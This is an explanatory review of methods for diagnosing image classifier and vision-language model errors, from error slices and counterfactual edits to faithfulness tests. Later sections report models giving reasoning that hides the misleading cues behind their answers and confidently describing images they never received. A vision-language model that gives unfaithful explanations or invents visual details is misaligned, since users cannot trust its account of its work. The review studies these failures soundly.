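First, a person or a language model lists attributes that might matter, such as the setting or the colour of the fur, and the possible values of each. A vision-language model then gives every image a value for every attribute by answering questions such as "Is the animal on a pasture, on a beach, in a barn or somewhere else?" Finally, a program groups the images by single values and by combinations of values, and compares the classifier's accuracy in each group with its overall accuracy.

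Suppose that a classifier is right on 90% of 1,000 animal photographs. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| Not on a beach | 940 | 867 | 92% |
| On a beach | 60 | 33 | 55% |
| Cows on a beach | 20 | 6 | 30% |

The cows on beaches make up 2% of the photographs but 14 of the 100 errors. The overall accuracy barely reflects this, because classifying all of those cows correctly would raise it only from 90% to 91.4%.

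### HiBug2

*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) automated the whole procedure. The list of attributes limits what such a method can find. The questions in an earlier version, HiBug, were mostly about the main object, so it would probably have missed the beach. HiBug2 uses GPT to propose attributes of the main object (such as its colour or pose), the background (such as the setting or the amount of clutter) and the whole image (such as its sharpness or lighting).

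Chen and colleagues interviewed engineers about common errors and concluded that most come from peculiarities of the data or the difficulty of the task. HiBug2 looks for peculiarities of the data by showing GPT pairs of images from the dataset and asking which attributes differ between them. It looks for difficult cases by asking which attributes could make two similar classes hard to tell apart.

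The possible answers need to be chosen as carefully as the questions. In HiBug, the answers to a question about people's ages included "young", "teens" and "12", so similar people could end up in different groups. HiBug2 sets the list of answers in advance, extends it based on a sample of the images, and adds "not visible" for attributes that some images don't show. One query covers all the attributes of an image and takes about six seconds. With 50 queries running in parallel, 10,000 images take about half an hour. An engineer has to do this only once per dataset, because the answers don't depend on the classifier.

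The number of combinations grows quickly as attributes are added. With 30 attributes of four values each, there are 120 possible groups defined by one attribute, 6,960 defined by two and 259,840 defined by three. HiBug2 builds combinations one attribute at a time and drops any group with fewer than 10 images. It can then skip every longer combination that contains the dropped one, because adding an attribute can't make a group larger. If only six photographs show cows on beaches at dusk, HiBug2 doesn't need to count the ones that are also blurred. It can't skip combinations based on accuracy in the same way, because accuracy may rise or fall when an attribute is added. For combinations of four attributes, the search was about 510 times as fast as checking every combination against every image.

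The program then removes any slice on which the classifier does better than on a parent slice, meaning the same slice with one attribute fewer. If the classifier is right on 75% of beach photographs that show a fence but only 55% of beach photographs overall, "beach with a fence" does not help explain the errors and is removed. "Cows on a beach", at 30%, is kept because the classifier does better on both parent slices, with an accuracy of 55% for beaches and, say, 81% for cows. A remaining slice counts as an error slice if its accuracy is at least 20 percentage points below the overall figure, which in this example means 70% or less.

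Chen and colleagues applied this to five ImageNet bear classes, including teddy bears, with 850 images per class. They tested a convolutional network, ResNet18, and two vision-language models, CLIP and BLIP, which classified each image by comparing it with the class names. Using combinations of three attributes, they found 1,086 error slices for ResNet18, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP. ResNet18 had trouble telling empty-handed white teddy bears from polar bears. BLIP misclassified most black bears with brownish fur, which suggests it relies more on colour than on the shape of the ears or back. It also tended to label black bears "sloth bear" when the picture contained something man-made, such as a zoo fence.

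Many of CLIP's 499 slices overlap, so one weakness can appear in the list under many descriptions. Chen and colleagues showed this with ResNet18 by training it further on 20 images of white, sitting teddy bears. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 87.5% on that slice and from 84.0% to 86.2% on slices that shared one of the two attributes, but fell from 82.9% to 79.1% on the others.

Some slices may also arise by chance. ResNet18 was right on 78% of a separate test set. Even if it were equally accurate on every kind of bear, it would get five or fewer right in about 5% of random groups of ten, and those groups would qualify as error slices. A search through thousands of small groups will find some of these, so it makes sense to check each slice on new images before acting on it.

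However, chance can't explain all of them. Chen and colleagues added about 500 training images that matched the worst slices, and ResNet18's accuracy on the test set rose from 78.0% to 83.9%. Adding the same number of randomly chosen images raised it to 81.7%, so matching the slices improved accuracy by about two percentage points more, a useful but modest gain.

### How many of the slices are real?

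In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the output of HiBug2 with failures that experts had identified. Their benchmark covers object detectors, which draw boxes around objects, rather than classifiers. Three researchers examined the errors of several detectors and described 21 recurring patterns, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person. A language model then judged whether each slice matched one of the patterns.

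HiBug2 produced 3,666 slices, of which 36% matched, and covered 71% of the patterns. Zhang and colleagues' method proposed 102 hypotheses, of which 74% matched, and covered 90%. They attribute the difference to the form of the descriptions. Their hypotheses are whole phrases, while HiBug2 describes images with separate tags such as "bicycle" and "partly hidden", which can't express what is hiding the bicycle or that a dumpster looks like a truck.

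The comparison somewhat favours their method, since they also designed the benchmark. They replaced every error outside the expert patterns with the correct answer, so the data is cleaner than an engineer's would be. Still, reading 3,666 descriptions, most of them irrelevant, would not save an engineer much work compared with looking at maps.

Zhang and colleagues also deal with the answering model's uncertainty. They ask it whether a region fits the hypothesis *h* and compare its scores *z* for the words "yes" and "no":

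match = exp(z(yes)) / (exp(z(yes)) + exp(z(no))).

They ignore regions with a match of 0.5 or less, sort the rest and check whether errors become more frequent as the match increases. If being partly hidden by a person causes errors, clear cases should fail more often than doubtful ones. Random mistakes by the answering model should produce no such trend. For example, the check rejected "very distant cars" because the errors followed no consistent trend. The check improved a combined measure of precision and coverage by 3.7% on average compared with a simple cut-off on the error rate, so the quality of the hypotheses probably matters more than the check.

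### Clustering first and describing afterwards

Methods that start with questions can find only the patterns those questions cover. Other methods group the images before anyone describes them. Alblas and colleagues do this with a contrastive vision-language model, which turns images with similar content into similar vectors.

The largest object usually dominates such a vector, so grouping the vectors directly would put cows with cows and seals with seals. Alblas and colleagues therefore subtract the average vector of each class from the vectors of its images. Roughly, the vector of a cow on a beach is "cow" plus "beach", and the average cow vector is "cow" plus "pasture". Subtracting the average leaves "beach" minus "pasture", which is how this photograph's surroundings differ from the usual ones. The method then groups the remainders, arranges ten images from each group in a collage, and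 prompts a generative model to list the five most important things the images have in common.

Alblas and colleagues added faults to photographs of dogs, chosen from effects such as motion blur, snow and black bars, and the method found them. It grouped photographs of military vehicles by their surroundings, but the descriptions of different groups overlapped. Alblas and colleagues conclude that the method can't yet replace human inspection. They suspect that the vision-language model had seen few military images and that the surroundings varied too little. The second explanation makes sense, because if every tank in the data stands in the same forest, subtracting the average tank removes the forest too.

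Chen and colleagues object that groups formed in this way often mix several attributes and that their descriptions can be nonsense, such as "a photo of setup by banana", which an earlier method of this kind produced. But the older approach is still competitive for image classifiers. Zhang and colleagues tested several methods on NICO++, a set of photographs in which they could plant correlations between objects and settings. They measured what fraction of the ten images that best fitted a slice belonged to the failing group. Across three strengths of correlation, their own method scored 0.64 to 0.69, and the best method that clusters first scored 0.60 to 0.67.

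### Error slices in chest X-rays

Hospitals already have words for many of their images, in the form of radiologists' reports and the data that the scanner stores. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, use these instead of asking a model questions. They group X-rays by their content, their true labels and the classifier's predictions. Then they look for words that are more typical of a failing group than of correctly classified X-rays with the same label:

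distinctiveness of a word = its average weight in the failing group − its average weight in the correct group.

The weight is high for words that are frequent in one text but rare in the others, so "the" gets a low weight and "tube" a high one.

Liu and colleagues planted three kinds of failure. They trained a classifier for collapsed lungs on X-rays in which tubes and other devices mostly went with patients who did not have the condition. They trained another to detect enlarged hearts with hardly any side views of sick patients. For the third, they gave 30% of the frontal X-rays with a finding the wrong label. They repeated each experiment 100 times with different samples. The scores are again the share of ten typical images that belonged to the planted group:

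| What the method grouped | Devices | Rare side views | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Images and scanner data | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Reports and scanner data | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Scanner data only | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| No grouping (all errors together) | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Adding scanner data to the images helped most with side views, which isn't surprising, since the scanner records the direction of the view. The scores are also best cases, because the method produced up to five groups per run and Liu and colleagues reported the one that best matched the planted failure. A hospital that doesn't know what is wrong with its classifier couldn't pick the best group this way.

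The words were often informative. "Tube" and "line" pointed to the devices, and "lateral" to the side views. For the wrong labels, "portable" kept appearing. Liu and colleagues explain that portable X-rays are frontal, so the word did lead to the planted group. But the errors came from the wrong labels in the training data, not from the portable machine or the frontal view, and no description of the test images could have revealed that.

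### A slice is a correlation

The wrong labels illustrate the main objection to error slices. The words describe the images rather than the classifier, and anything else those images share could be causing the errors.

Take the cows on beaches again and suppose that someone also asks how far away each cow is. These numbers are invented too:

| | On a beach | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Cow far away | 3 of 16 correct (19%) | 4 of 20 correct (20%) |
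| Cow nearby | 3 of 4 correct (75%) | 152 of 160 correct (95%) |

The classifier misclassifies distant cows about equally often on and off the beach. It does badly on beach cows mainly because most of them are far away, so training on more beach images might not help much. Sand may also cause some errors, but the table has too few nearby cows on beaches to tell. There are only four, and HiBug2 would have dropped a group that small. This kind of comparison also works only if someone thought to ask about distance.

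Comparing several classifiers can help show whether a slice contains pictures that are hard in general, since most classifiers should fail on those. Chen and colleagues found that the worst 10% of slices overlapped by 86% on average among four object detectors, but by 31% among their three bear classifiers. They conclude that the detectors mostly struggled with the same difficult scenes, while the classifiers' failures depended more on the data. This suggests that many of the bear slices reflect something about the particular classifier, but it doesn't prove that the named attributes caused the errors.

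The answering model's mistakes also put some photographs in the wrong slice, which can change the slice's average a lot when the attribute is rare. Chen and colleagues think that a few wrong answers hardly change the average, but that is true only for common attributes. Suppose the answering model is right about the setting in 95% of the 1,000 photographs, whether or not they show a beach. It recognises 57 of the 60 beaches, but it also reports a beach in 47 of the 940 other photographs. Nearly half of the "beach" group is then not on a beach, and the classifier's accuracy on the group is about 72% instead of 55%. With a threshold of 70%, the method would miss the slice.

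The answering model's mistakes are harder to detect when they aren't random. If the model tends to report a beach whenever a photograph is hazy, and haze causes the classifier's errors, "beach" will appear to explain them. The trend check that Zhang and colleagues propose might not help, because the model could also answer "yes" most confidently for the haziest photographs.

### Changing one attribute and watching the score

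One can test whether the beach matters by changing it, leaving the cow as it is and running the classifier again. *Explaining in Style* (2021) made this kind of change with a generative network called StylEx. The paper criticised earlier generators for changing every relevant attribute at once, which makes it impossible to tell which one mattered.

StylEx has many internal settings, each of which changes some aspect of a picture. The method nudges one setting at a time, in both directions, and measures the average change in the class score over many images. It picks the setting with the largest effect, removes the images that this setting alone explains, and repeats the process with the rest. For a classifier that separates cats from dogs, the most influential settings controlled whether the mouth was open, the shape of the eyes, and whether the ears were pointed or hanging. The method does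 not name these attributes, so a person has to look at the altered pictures and describe what changed.

SAIA, a more recent system, starts from written hypotheses instead. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) describe how a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, uses a set of tools to investigate a classifier. The model can find the real photographs that score highest for a class, generate new pictures from a description, edit existing ones, and run the classifier on all of them. It writes several hypotheses about what raises or lowers the score, designs experiments to test them, and revises the list after each round of results.

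SAIA tests each conclusion on new pictures. Suppose it concludes that a teddy bear detector gives higher scores to bears in educational settings. A separate copy of the language model writes ten descriptions of teddy bears in such settings and ten of teddy bears elsewhere. An image generator turns these into pictures, and the detector scores them. If the two groups' average scores are too close, SAIA starts another round with this evidence. In this case, the highest scores went to pictures of children playing with the bear, so SAIA changed its hypothesis to match. Most investigations end after two to four rounds, and the limit is ten, which costs about $3.

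### How well SAIA finds a planted reliance

Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models in which they had planted 18 kinds of reliance on particular attributes. Each model consists of an object detector and a second network that checks for an attribute. If the attribute is missing, the model lowers the detector's score. One model gives vases their full score only if they hold flowers, another scores birds higher on beaches, and a third scores ties higher when men wear them. The researchers made some models rely on unlikely attributes, such as by scoring aprons higher when men wear them, to test whether SAIA only repeats common stereotypes.

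They compared SAIA with three alternatives. One described what the highest-scoring photographs had in common, without running experiments. MAIA, an earlier agent, ran experiments with the same tools but didn't test its conclusion afterwards. The third ran ten such agents and kept the best conclusion.

One measure was how well each conclusion predicted which of 20 new pictures would score high or low. SAIA did better than all three alternatives, and its results improved from round to round. SAIA uses a very similar test to decide whether to stop, so part of its advantage on this measure is built in. For a more independent measure, Li and colleagues had another language model compare the conclusions with the true description of each planted reliance. For strong reliances, the model rated SAIA's conclusion the closer match in 59% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the alternative, where 50%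 would mean no difference. SAIA's advantage was smaller for weak reliances, and its conclusions predicted scores less well for the unlikely preferences.

Combinations of attributes were harder to identify. Li and colleagues built five models that required two attributes at once, such as a bench that was both wooden and on a beach, and five that required either one. SAIA identified both attributes in four of the first five models but in only one of the second five. MAIA never identified both. For the bench that could be either wooden or on a beach, SAIA's answer was "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings", which describes things that often accompany wood instead of the wood itself. Error slices have the same problem. A classifier that uses either sand or a dark shape as evidence for "seal" might be equally hard to diagnose.

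### Teachers and pedestrians

SAIA also found that models relied on an image's setting in ways nobody had deliberately built in. CLIP gave higher scores for "teacher" to images set in classrooms and for "scientist" to images set in traditional laboratories. YOLOv8, a detector that Li and colleagues tested for use in self-driving cars, gave pedestrians higher confidence scores when the image included a crosswalk.

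These findings came from generated pictures, so Li and colleagues checked them on real photographs with and without the attribute. The table shows the average scores:

| Model and class | Attribute | Generated: with / without | Real: with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

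The result for pedestrians is worrying because a car must also recognise people who cross away from crosswalks. However, the real photographs again show only a correlation. Pedestrians on a crosswalk may well be closer to the camera or easier to see than those at the side of a road, which could explain why the gap is twice as large in the real photographs as in the generated ones.

For teachers, the gap shrinks to 0.02 in real photographs. Even that may matter, because CLIP usually multiplies its scores by about 100 before the softmax. A difference of 0.02 then changes the odds of "teacher" against another label by a factor of about seven, if the other label's score stays the same. But a classroom may also raise the score for "student", so explaining an error would require running SAIA's experiments on the difference between the two scores.

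It is also debatable whether relying on the classroom is a fault. Outside a classroom, a teacher looks like any other adult, so a person would use the setting too. Li and colleagues leave this judgement to the model's users.

### What an edit may change by accident

Biases in an image generator can limit what experiments with its pictures reveal. The generator that Li and colleagues used almost always drew a man when prompted for a person wearing a tie, so an agent might never find out how a tie detector responds to women. To measure the effect, they made the generator draw men in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of such pictures and women in the rest. SAIA found the detector's planted preference for men every time, but it needed more rounds when the generator drew mostly men. In another test, half of the requests produced unrelated pictures, and SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the affected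 trials.

Editing a photograph gives more control than generating a new one, because most of the picture should stay the same. But an editor that replaces the beach with a pasture may also change the cow's lighting, shadow, outline or size, or leave fine traces that a classifier can detect but a person can't see. StylEx can introduce such changes even before it makes an edit, because it has to redraw each photograph with its own generator. To limit these changes, its training penalises redrawn pictures that the classifier scores differently from the originals.

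The choice of replacement matters too, as it does in deletion tests. If the classifier's top answer becomes "cow" after grass replaces the sand, either the sand was misleading or the classifier needs grass to recognise a cow. Trying snow, a road and a barn floor as well would help distinguish these explanations.

A control edit can measure the accidental effects of editing. In an invented example, the "cow" score is 1 below the "seal" score in the original photograph. After an editor replaces the beach with a pasture, the "cow" score is 2 above the "seal" score, so the difference has risen by 3. When the same editor instead replaces the beach with a different beach, the "cow" score is 0.4 below, a rise of 0.6. Editing alone accounts for that 0.6, which leaves about 2.4 for the change of setting. DeGrave and colleagues used the same logic when they swapped random patches between X-rays, in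 addition to the letters.

### Adding words to a saliency map

Some researchers add words to the saliency map, so that it describes a property as well as showing a location. *TextCAM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes these words from the same feature maps that methods like Grad-CAM add up.

For each feature map, TextCAM collects the images that activate it most and those that activate it least. It converts them into CLIP vectors and finds the direction *p* that best separates the two groups. If the first group shows striped things and the second doesn't, *p* should point towards "striped". To explain a prediction, it adds up these directions:

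T = Σ w(k) a(k) p(k), summed over all feature maps k,

where w is the weight of the feature map for the chosen class and a is its average activation in the photograph. TextCAM then searches a vocabulary for a few words whose CLIP vectors together come close to T. It can also sort the feature maps by word and draw a separate map for each. For a photograph of an egret, it connected "feathered" and "long-necked" with different parts of the bird.

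Unlike the answers of a separate model, these words depend on the classifier's own activations and weights, but that does not establish that they are faithful. Zhao and colleagues tested them on rendered scenes with red or blue cubes and balls, using one classifier for shape and another for colour. The two classifiers' maps of the same object were almost identical, but TextCAM produced "cube" for one and "blue" for the other. The top word was correct for all 100 test images per classifier. However, the correct word was always the classifier's own class, so a method that merely repeated a correct prediction would also have scored 100%.

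Another experiment comes closer to a real test. Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise cubes, balls and cylinders, using pictures in which 90% of the cubes were blue, 90% of the balls red and 90% of the cylinders yellow. They then switched off the 175 of its 2,048 feature channels that carried the most information about colour. On test pictures with balanced colours, accuracy rose from 75.7% to 84.3%. TextCAM's words shifted from colours to shapes, reflecting the change in what the classifier used, while the Grad-CAM maps stayed in the same places.

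However, the improvement in accuracy is not evidence that TextCAM's words describe the channels correctly, because Zhao and colleagues chose the 175 channels with an internal probe for colour, not with TextCAM. A more direct test would have switched off the channels that TextCAM linked to colour words and compared the result with switching off the same number of other channels.

AmalthAI, an open-source platform for archaeologists, combines maps and language in a simpler way. In *AmalthAI*, Chatzisavvas, Alvanos and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to identify ancient textile techniques and materials from modern test imprints in clay. When a classifier makes a mistake, the platform gives a small vision-language model the photograph, the Grad-CAM map, the correct and predicted labels, and the probabilities of all classes. The model then writes a possible explanation for the error. Its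 instructions are to describe the photograph and the map separately and to avoid claims that the images don't support.

Chatzisavvas and colleagues present four such explanations but did not test any against the classifier. The model that writes them has no access to the classifier's activations, and it is given both labels. If the labels show that the classifier mistook nettle for flax, the model can describe what the two have in common without using the map. An archaeologist may find the explanation convincing because it describes these shared features. The experts who used the platform also find nettle hard to identify, but Chatzisavvas and colleagues acknowledge that, despite this agreement, the classifier may still rely on peculiarities of the dataset.

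A simple way to test such explanations is to give the vision-language model the map of a different photograph, or a false predicted label, and see whether its explanation changes. If it gives much the same reason with the wrong map, the explanation did not depend on the map. This test is similar to randomizing a network's weights to test a saliency map. An explanation that passes must still correctly predict how the classifier behaves. If it attributes an error to loose fibres at the edge of an imprint, for example, smoothing out those fibres should lower the score of the wrong class.

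## What do questions show when they are put to the model that made the error?

A separate model's explanation of why a classifier failed is only a guess. Some models can both label a picture and answer questions about it. If such a model labels the beach cow a seal, we can ask it what the animal is standing on, whether it has hooves and why the label is "seal". The answers come from the same network that made the mistake, but they may still reflect what people usually say about such pictures rather than what the network computed from this one.

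### When answers were classes

Early VQA systems were classifiers. One part turned the picture into numbers, another did the same for the question, and a final layer scored each answer in a fixed list. A system from 2017, for example, chose among the 3,000 most frequent answers in its training data. It treated "red" and "two" as classes, just as an image classifier treats "seal" and "cow", so saliency methods could produce a map for each answer.

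Selvaraju and colleagues, for example, drew maps of the fire hydrant for the answers "red", "yellow" and "yellow and red". The map for "yellow and red" marked the whole hydrant. The model had apparently connected each colour with the right part of the picture.

To find out whether this was typical, researchers compared such maps with human attention. Volunteers had sharpened the parts of blurred photographs they needed to see to answer questions. On 1,374 question-and-photograph pairs, Grad-CAM's rank correlation with the human maps was only 0.136, where random maps score 0. Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues (2016) measured 0.173 for occlusion and 0.292 for guided backpropagation in *Towards Transparent AI Systems*. The correlation between different people's maps was 0.623.

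A low correlation with human attention could mean that the model used the wrong regions or that the map marked the wrong ones. A higher correlation also doesn't make a method more faithful to the model. Guided backpropagation came closest to human attention, but its maps of ordinary photographs barely depend on the network's weights.

Goyal and colleagues got a more useful result from the model's answers. They covered the cells of a 16 by 16 grid over the image one at a time and counted how often the answer changed. In 72% of cases, this count correctly predicted whether the original answer was right. The model was right on a little over half of such questions, so the count contained information about its errors.

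### Right answers without looking

A VQA model can often answer correctly by giving the most common answer to that kind of question in its training data. Researchers call this pattern in the data an answer prior. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2018) noted that models overwhelmingly answered "2" to "How many ...?" and "white" to "What color is ...?". Such answers score well on ordinary tests because they are also common in the test data. Crowd workers in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' study had learned to use this tendency to predict that a model would answer "no" to "Is it raining?"

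Agrawal and colleagues therefore divided an existing dataset differently. They grouped questions by their opening words and correct answer, so that "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belonged together if both answers were "white". They put each whole group into either the training set or the test set. A model might then be trained on many white things and have to recognise a black dog in the test. The kinds of pictures stayed the same, and about 95% of the test answers were among the 1,000 most common answers in the training set.

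They trained and tested each model on both versions of the data:

| Model | Accuracy, original division | Accuracy, new division |
|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for each type of question | 35.1% | 8.4% |
| Network that receives only the question | 48.2% | 20.2% |
| The same kind of network with the picture added | 54.4% | 23.5% |
| Neural module network | 54.8% | 29.6% |
| Stacked attention network | 55.9% | 26.9% |
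| Winner of the 2016 VQA contest | 61.0% | 34.4% |

On the original split, a network without access to the pictures answered 48.2% of the questions correctly, and adding the pictures raised this by only about six percentage points. Pictures made almost no difference on questions about numbers, where the network without them scored 33.7% and the stacked attention network, which used them, scored 33.5%.

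The yes-or-no questions show how strongly the models relied on the priors. On the new split, the stacked attention network answered 35.3% of them correctly, while random guessing would have gotten about half right. The network had learned which answer usually went with a question's opening words, and the test set reversed that pattern.

The drop exaggerates how little the models used the pictures. A model that combines evidence from the picture with a prior will do badly on a test that reverses the prior, even if it would do well on ordinary photographs. Priors are also useful when a picture is unclear. But a correct answer to "What colour is the sand?" is weak evidence that the model used the sand in the picture if "yellow" was also the usual answer in training.

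### Questions with the wrong words

*Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) examined the system with 3,000 possible answers, which was 61.1% accurate. It applied integrated gradients to the words of the question instead of the pixels. The baseline was an empty question with the same picture, so the contributions showed how the words changed the probability of the chosen answer.

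The system correctly answered "very" to the question "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building". Few of the words contributed much to this answer. When the researchers replaced words that had contributed little, the system gave the same answer to "how spherical are the white bricks on either side of the building" and even to a question about how fast the bricks were speaking.

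Across the dataset, the most influential words were often general ones such as "what", "how" and "there". When Mudrakarta and colleagues deleted every word except "color" from all the questions, the system kept more than half of its original accuracy. They also replaced the subject of each question with an unsuitable word such as "childhood" or "tweet". The system still gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

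Words that should not have mattered, on the other hand, caused many errors:

| Words added before the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.1% |
| "what is the answer to" | 31.7% |
| "in not many words" | 32.5% |
| "in not a lot of words" | 35.5% |
| "answer this for me" | 49.8% |
| "tell me" | 51.3% |
| "answer this" | 55.7% |

The researchers built the first three phrases from words with large contributions and used the last three as a comparison. The system answered only 19% of the questions correctly with all three of the first phrases, compared with 46.9% for the last three. The contributions therefore predicted which changes would lower accuracy the most, which many saliency maps of pictures fail to do.

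Mudrakarta and colleagues conclude that the system relied largely on the picture, whereas Agrawal and colleagues found that similar systems relied largely on the question. The findings are compatible because a system can use "how many" to select a type of answer, use the picture's general appearance to choose among the common answers of that type, and ignore the subject of the question and the details of the picture.

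### The right label for the right reason

Today's vision-language models can classify a picture, answer follow-up questions and give reasons. *Doubly Right Object Recognition* (Mao, Teotia and colleagues, 2023) proposed scoring the label and the reason together. A prediction is doubly right only if both are correct.

They asked the language model GPT-3 which visible features distinguish each class, such as a crater at the top of a volcano or smoke coming out of it. They then used Google to find pictures that showed both the class and the feature. The model under test compared each picture with sentences for every combination of class and reason, in the form "This is a photo of a volcano because there is a crater at the top". The sentences closest to the picture counted as the model's answer.

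These are the results for the largest CLIP model in the comparison, on versions of four standard sets of classes:

| Classes | Label and reason right | Only label right | Only reason right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 42.6% | 44.5% | 7.1% | 5.8% |
| Food101 (101 dishes) | 5.7% | 70.1% | 4.3% | 19.9% |
| SUN (397 scenes) | 0.9% | 24.3% | 11.2% | 63.6% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 0.7% | 50.0% | 4.3% | 44.9% |

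CLIP got the label right for half of the ImageNet pictures but almost never chose the right reason as well. This is partly because the scoring uses only one official reason per picture, taken from the search that found it. If a picture from a search for a peacock's crest also shows its long tail, "a long tail" is true but counts as wrong unless the crest is also among the model's top choices. With 5,810 possible descriptions for ImageNet, this must happen often.

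Mao and colleagues then trained a "why prompt", a small set of extra tokens added to the picture's patch tokens. The prompt raised the doubly right score from 42.6% to 70.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 5.7% to 25.3% on Food101. On SUN, the score rose from 0.9% to 6.7%, but the share of correct labels, with or without a correct reason, fell from 25.2% to 15.0%.

The benchmark measures whether a reason is true of the picture, not whether it is faithful to what decided the label. A model can learn that craters go with volcanoes and select the sentence about the crater, even if the dark slope or the sky decided the label. A true reason can still help explain an error. If the model labels a volcano "mountain" and selects the crater at the top as its reason, it has probably registered the crater but failed to connect it with the right name.

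Models that write out their reasoning can also reach a right answer through false descriptions. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) separate the steps that describe the picture from those that draw conclusions, and have other vision-language models check each description against the picture. This can catch a false description, such as flippers on a cow, but it can't detect when a true description played no part in the answer.

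### Do the stated reasons match what drove the answer?

Testing that requires changing the picture. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that removed one object from each of several thousand photographs. If removing a backpack changes a model's answer a lot, a faithful explanation should mention the backpack.

The researchers compared the probabilities of the possible answers before and after the removal:

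shift = ½ Σ |p(before) − p(after)|, summed over the possible answers.

Suppose that removing the backpack changes the probabilities of three answers from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The shift is half of 0.3 + 0.3 + 0, or 0.3. The researchers then correlated the size of the shift with whether the explanation mentioned the object, across all photographs. If explanations mentioned objects regardless of their effect, the correlation would be about 0.

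In tests of eight open models on two sets of questions, the average correlations were 0.20 and 0.13 when a model explained itself before answering, and 0.30 and 0.26 when it answered first. Explaining afterwards gave the higher correlation for all eight models on both sets, but even 0.30 is weak. An explanation written after the answer can't have produced that answer, and it may match better simply because it was written to justify an answer already given.

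A simpler score made the models look much better. It counted a failure only if removing the object changed the top answer and the explanation left out the object. Most models scored above 90%, but the top answer seldom changed, so there were few chances to fail. Qwen3.5-9B scored 91.9% on the full set, which means it failed in 8.1% of all cases. In a sample of 500 cases, removing the object changed its answer 13.8% of the time when it explained itself first. If the sample was typical, the explanation left out the object in more than half of the cases where the answer changed.

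Some of those changes may have nothing to do with the object. When the researchers used the same editing program to redraw the 500 pictures without removing anything, the model's answer still changed in 8.0% of cases. The average shift was clearly larger when the object was removed, so the overall finding holds, but a single changed answer is poor evidence that the object mattered.

Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, deliberately introduced the cause of the error instead. They showed small open models scenes of coloured shapes and asked, for example, for the colour of an eight-sided polygon. They added marks to the picture that indicated one of the possible answers, and in some trials a written hint that indicated the same answer, but left the polygon itself unchanged.

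With misleading marks alone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the wrong answer they indicated in 44 of 50 scenes that it had answered correctly without them. In 40 of these 44 errors, its reasoning did not mention the marks. It described a purple polygon as red, as if reporting an observation. When the researchers added a misleading hint, such errors rose to 49, but those in which the reasoning mentioned neither the marks nor the hint fell to 6. In 35 of the 49 errors, the reasoning mentioned only the hint, so anyone reading it would still have missed the marks.

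A newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, followed the cues less often. With both cues present, it followed them in 24 of 48 scenes. It mentioned a cue in all 48, so the mentions did not indicate which answers were wrong.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to state its visual evidence and mention any cues. On 40 matched scenes, unacknowledged errors fell from 6 to 0, but total errors stayed at 39. On recoloured photographs, the same request raised the error rate from 83.1% to 95.4%. The samples and models are small, but the results show that a model can openly discuss a misleading cue without discounting it.

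### Answers with no picture at all

Modern models can still answer many visual questions without an image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent questions about pictures, without the pictures, to leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When given the kind of instructions that benchmarks often use, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. Their descriptions included car number plates and, in medical cases, melanomas and heart attacks.

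Asadi and colleagues then measured how much accuracy four such models kept without pictures on six benchmarks:

mirage score = accuracy without pictures / accuracy with pictures.

The average was 70% to 80%, and medical benchmarks had the highest scores. The researchers also trained a small text-only language model on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from that benchmark, it beat all the leading vision-language models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. It evidently learned from patterns in the wording and the answer options.

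The mirage score does not correct for lucky guesses. For example, if a model scored 80% with pictures and 60% without them on questions with four options, its mirage score would be 75%. Guessing alone would give 25%. Subtracting that from both accuracies leaves 55 and 35 percentage points, which would lower the score to 64%.

A model may use a picture and still give the answer it would have guessed without it, so a score of 75% doesn't mean that the model ignored three quarters of the pictures it received. *Mirage Probes* (2026) acknowledges that the output alone can't show whether a model used the picture, so it tests whether internal probes can.

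The wording of the request also affects the result. Models did much worse when Asadi and colleagues told them the picture was missing and asked them to guess. Someone who tests a question by asking for a guess may therefore wrongly conclude that the question can't be answered without the picture.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) attributes this behaviour to training. Models learn to give high probability to the correct answer *A*, given the question *Q* and the picture *V*. The most that a model can lose on average by ignoring the picture is the information that the picture adds once the question is known:

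cost of ignoring the picture = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where H is entropy, the average uncertainty about the answer. Suppose that 95% of the bananas in the training pictures are yellow and the rest are green. A model that answers "What colour is the banana?" without looking loses at most 0.29 bits per question. If half were green, it would lose up to 1 bit. More training data with the same proportions would not make looking any more rewarding.

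The picture matters much more in some subject areas than in others. The paper reports that, in ten subject areas, at least one of five models answered 46.1% of the questions correctly without the picture. Adding the picture raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point in one area and by 77 in another. A high score in one area is therefore no evidence that the same model uses the pictures in another.

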